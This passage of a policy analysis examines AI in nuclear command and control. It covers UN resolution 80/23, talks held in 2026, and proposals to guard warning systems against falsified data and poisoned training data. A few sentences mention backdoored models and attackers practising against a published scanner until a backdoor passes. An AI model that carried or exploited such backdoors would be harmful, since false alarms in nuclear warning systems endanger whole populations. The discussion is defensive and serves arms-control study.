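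A pledge that dealt with false data would have to specify what the human decision-maker sees. For example, a government could promise never to launch on a warning that had passed only through learned models, and to show decision-makers the origin of every report behind an assessment. It could use its own exercises to test whether officers follow these rules. An opponent still could not verify compliance, but the government would benefit from following the rules even if the opponent did not believe the pledge.

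### The General Assembly and resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Mexico proposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

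The preamble to UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), comes close to addressing the problem of false data. It expresses concern about "exploitation or intrusion", biases that affect training data, and misleading outputs that could lead to nuclear use. But the resolution's only demand of states is that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on this and calls for confidence-building measures, which are steps short of binding arms limits that make states less likely to misread each other. The resolution is not legally binding.

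Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that states have not yet agreed on what human control means or what counts as oversight. They also list poisoned training data among the risks. The resolution would address that risk much more directly if oversight were defined to include checking where training data came from.

The nuclear-armed states gave different reasons for not supporting the resolution. Mennesson and Harjani report that Russia thought the Assembly should not discuss the issue until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the resolution did not account for risks outside command systems, or for differences in how nuclear states manage those systems and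 what they disclose.

The complaint about benefits has some basis. The resolution recognises that AI could help verify disarmament, but not that it might help officers notice a broken sensor or a false alarm. Pakistan's first objection also matters for readiness information, because that information may come from conventional intelligence tools.

Some of the states that abstained agree with the basic principle. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) finds the same commitment to human judgement in the resolution and in a 2026 statement by India to the Conference on Disarmament.

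### A year of further talks

The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not address AI and nuclear weapons at their 2026 review conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

In June, states met in Geneva for three days of informal talks on military AI in general, which a companion resolution had set up. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that most of the discussion concerned conventional war, although some participants warned about AI in nuclear command. Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information, but reached no consensus. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measures, and the United States did not attend. South Korea's ambassador suggested that states use the following months to prepare proposals for the General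 Assembly.

Resolution 80/23 had already put AI in nuclear command back on the agenda for the Assembly's autumn 2026 session, and Mexico continued to press the issue. *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (Luna, 2026) quotes Mexico's foreign secretary on 3 November describing an international initiative to keep AI from making decisions about the use of weapons of mass destruction, which is another rule about who decides.

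At a forum in New York in late November, Braulio Fausto, a disarmament adviser at Mexico's UN mission, said that the output of military AI depends heavily on the quality of the available data, and warned that such systems could build disinformation into military responses (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to keep talking. American and Russian opposition had weakened the text, which left open whether any future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). At a conference in early December, parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called for keeping those weapons under human control, as Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports. None of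 the nuclear powers attended.

### Five proposals

Specialists have proposed measures that deal more directly with false information. Wehsener and colleagues group confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear command into four kinds: limits on its use, shared standards, training for officials, and better communication in a crisis. They see considerable obstacles to a full arms control treaty, partly because governments do not yet know how much military advantage they would give up.

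| Proposal | Who gains most | What would count as a breach | Could anyone verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on cyber interference with NC3 | States with weak cyber defences, and the opponents they might attack by mistake | Entering a protected network, or changing data in it | Only if the victim finds the intruder and identifies it |
| Notice of suspected data corruption | The victim's opponent, which learns that a rival may be acting on bad information | Hiding a serious case | Rarely, and usually after the danger has passed |
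| A hotline for checking an alarm | Both sides, if the alarm is false | Failing to answer, or lying | Partly, if each side can compare the answer with its own sensors |
| Exchanged force data | The side with poorer intelligence, though both get a reference | A false or missing declaration | Yes, with satellites and inspections |
| Shared testing standards | States that are just starting to adopt AI | Little, if the standards are voluntary | Not on classified models |

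### Banning interference with nuclear command

The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities comes closest to such a ban, but it covers only physical harm. An intruder who changed a base's count of ready missiles from 10 to 4 would not injure anyone or damage any equipment, so the agreement would probably not apply.

Negotiators would first have to decide whether to ban all entry into protected networks or only tampering. A ban on tampering alone would still let spies enter a network to read data. But reconnaissance and preparation for sabotage can look the same to the victim, so a state that found an intruder might not be able to tell whether the rule had been broken. A ban on all entry would be easier to apply, since any foreign software in a protected network would be a breach. Governments would find it harder to accept, because it would also ban spying inside those networks.

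Verification is the more serious problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state can store a cyber exploit on a laptop, and revealing the exploit to the other side makes it useless. A victim may also be reluctant to prove an accusation, since the evidence could reveal how it caught the intruder.

A simple calculation shows what an agreement can still change. Suppose secret access to an opponent's network is worth g to a state if nobody finds it, and discovery would cost the state c. If the victim discovers the intrusion with probability s, breaking the rule does not pay when:

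s · c > (1 − s) · g

If a state has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the harm it would suffer if caught must be more than 19 times the value of the access to deter an intrusion. If better monitoring raises that chance to 20 per cent, the threshold falls to four times. An agreement can increase the harm, because a state caught breaking an explicit promise faces more blame and has a harder time calling its intrusion normal spying. It does little to increase the chance of discovery, so it would work best alongside better detection.

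An earlier cyber pledge that could not be verified has a mixed record. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye reported the following year that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen sharply, but the fall had started in 2014, before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

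The strongest argument for a ban may be that it would restrain a government's own agencies. A president who had accepted one could order cyber units to leave foreign warning networks alone, or to get approval at the highest level before accessing one. Nobody would have to disclose an exploit to comply. The order would reduce the risk of an agency accidentally starting a crisis while gathering intelligence, even though the opponent could never confirm that the order existed.

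Sensors that serve both conventional and nuclear missions make the rule harder to define. A commander in a conventional war would not give up the option of blinding an enemy radar just because it also provides warning of nuclear attack. An agreement could ban falsifying data from such sensors but still allow forces to jam them. A military whose sensor is jammed at least knows that it has stopped working, whereas it may trust a falsified report. But a sudden loss of warning can also look like the start of a nuclear attack, so this compromise would remove only part of the danger.

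Another option is to protect only the systems that exist mainly for nuclear warning or launch orders. States would be reluctant to name them, because an adversary could use the list to choose targets. They could use a general description instead, but would then disagree about what it covered.

Even if every member obeyed a ban, false information could still reach military AI systems. The ban would not bind criminals or states that had not joined. It also would not stop a state from setting out decoys on its own territory, which governments regard as a legitimate way to protect their missiles, and it would not clearly apply to a false document on a public website that a company later collected for training.

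### Reporting corrupted data

An updated Article 3 could name poisoned models and falsified data, and could include more countries. The United States and China have no comparable duty to tell each other about interference with their warning systems.

A notice could be short. A government might say that it had found unreliable data in part of its warning system, had taken that part out of use, and was not changing the alert level of its forces. It would not need to say how it found the problem or whom it suspected. If the opponent then saw unusual activity at a command centre, it would have a harmless explanation to consider.

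States want to know about each other's errors. After the press reported the 1979 false alarm at NORAD, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

The main objection is that the victim gets little from sending the notice. The victim would be admitting a weakness, and may alert the intruder before investigators have finished. An opponent might also suspect a trick, since a state preparing to attack could use a story about faulty computers to explain away signs of its preparations. Under a voluntary arrangement, states would therefore mostly report old or minor cases. Those reports could still be useful, because a record of past notices would help each side judge a new one.

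Agreements to share information about AI incidents would have some precedent. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices that exchange treaty messages, to ask each other about worrying cyber incidents. The Obama administration used this channel in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) also includes incident sharing and crisis hotlines among measures suited to large AI models. Many such measures would need to include the companies that build the models, since a company might discover a poisoned model before any government did.

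### Calling to check an alarm

An officer who sees incoming missiles on a screen could in principle call the country that appears to have launched them. But that country would deny attacking whether or not it had, so a bare denial should not change the officer's estimate of whether the attack is real.

A call between governments becomes useful when it provides new evidence. At the end of 1999, Russian and American officers sat together at a centre in Colorado and watched American warning data, in case the date change to 2000 caused computer faults. In June 2000 the two presidents agreed to set up a permanent joint centre in Moscow to share launch data from both countries' warning systems. Disputes over taxes and liability delayed it, relations worsened, and it never opened.

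Such a centre would have helped most with a false report of a launch by a third country, or with a falsified display in one capital that did not match the other's data. It would have helped less with an alleged attack by one partner on the other, who would have had reason to doubt the suspected attacker's data. The data would also have had to arrive within minutes and stay separate from national warning data, so that one manipulation could not affect both.

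A hotline has a better chance of correcting a false report that an opponent's forces are dispersing, because there are hours or days to respond and the opponent can do more than deny it. Under the 1991 START treaty, for example, either side could ask the other to bring the mobile missile launchers at a chosen base into the open, and the other had to display them within 12 hours so that satellites could count them. Displaying all 12 launchers at a base would have contradicted a planted report that six had left. START expired in 2009, and New START did not include this procedure.

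The request would have to go over a link separate from the systems under suspicion, and someone would have to answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. China has tended to treat crisis calls as something the other side must earn through its behaviour, whereas the United States wants them most when relations are worst.

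### Force data as a fixed reference

Declarations from the opponent provide a fixed reference that can expose slow falsification, and an intruder in one's own network did not create them.

Suppose an opponent has 12 launchers at a base, and an attacker adds one imaginary launcher a month to an intelligence model's estimates. After six months the model's estimate is 18. If the opponent has declared 12, with identification numbers, analysts can see the difference of six and look for the cause. The declaration might be false, the model might be wrong, or new launchers might have arrived, and an inspection could show which.

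The attacker could also try to change the stored declaration, so a government should keep a copy where the model and its operators cannot alter it. The opponent's copy also serves as a backup.

Data exchanges are of limited use for checking readiness information. New START's declarations covered how many missiles and bombers each side had and where it based them, not how many were ready to fire on a given day. They could have exposed a report of launchers that did not exist, but not a false claim that real ones had gone on alert. More frequent reports on alert levels would help detect such a claim, but they could also show an attacker when best to strike. This risk worries countries with small forces most, and China has long argued that a weaker nuclear power cannot safely be as open as the United States and Russia.

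Cryptography may ease the conflict between openness and secrecy. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten described one method in 2019. A state writes down the details of each weapon, adds a long random number to each entry and calculates a code from each result. It gives the other side only the codes, which reveal nothing about the entries. If a question arises later, the state can disclose one entry and its random number. The other side then recalculates the code, and a match proves that nobody has changed the entry since the exchange.

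This lets a state answer a specific doubt in a crisis without having revealed its whole force in advance. But like a digital signature, the code does not prove the statement was true, so inspectors would still need to compare some entries with real weapons.

### Shared standards for testing

Governments have a reason to help opponents avoid accidents. In 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, publicly described the coded locks that the United States was fitting to some nuclear weapons. The locks made the weapons safer by guarding against unauthorised use, and did not make them more destructive. McNaughton described them partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones.

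Shoker and colleagues note that research on an AI model's safety is largely separate from research on its performance, so states and companies can cooperate on safety without giving away their work on performance. Nuclear-armed states could agree on basic practices, such as recording the origin of training data, keeping one warning channel free of machine-learning models, and testing how operators respond to false reports. They could also share artificial test data that contains planted backdoors but reveals nothing about real sensors.

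Describing a defence also helps attackers get round it. If every state used the same published scanner, an attacker could practise against it until a backdoor passed. States should therefore share goals and general methods more freely than the exact tests they run. No one could check whether another state followed the standards on its classified systems, but a state that ignored them would be the first to suffer, through false alarms from its own systems.

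Testing standards could also help deter attacks, including some that the tests might not detect. If China knew that the United States tested its warning software thoroughly, it might be less confident that it could corrupt that software.

### Can the nuclear powers agree?

American and Russian opposition rules out a binding global treaty for now. The United States voted for the first UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but against its successor in 2025, which it said risked creating "a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It made that objection to the successor, not to the separate resolution on nuclear command, but the same objection would apply to most attempts to write universal rules.

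It applies less to small arrangements between rivals. The American–Chinese pledge of 2024 was one sentence long and required no inspections or new institution. Russia has objected that nuclear-weapon states should talk first. If it means this, those states could discuss notices and hotlines among themselves. The five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises most recently issued a joint statement on avoiding nuclear war in January 2022. The statement did not lead to lasting cooperation, as Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

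States can also act without a formal agreement. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar steps. The two sides withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections. The United States later accused Russia of failing to complete its part, but there was no agreed procedure for checking whether it had.

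Orders to stay out of foreign warning networks could begin the same way. One government could announce the rule, describe in general terms what it covered, and invite others to match it. If the others didn't, the first government would have given up some opportunities for espionage and sabotage, but its own operators would still be less likely to frighten a nuclear-armed opponent by mistake.
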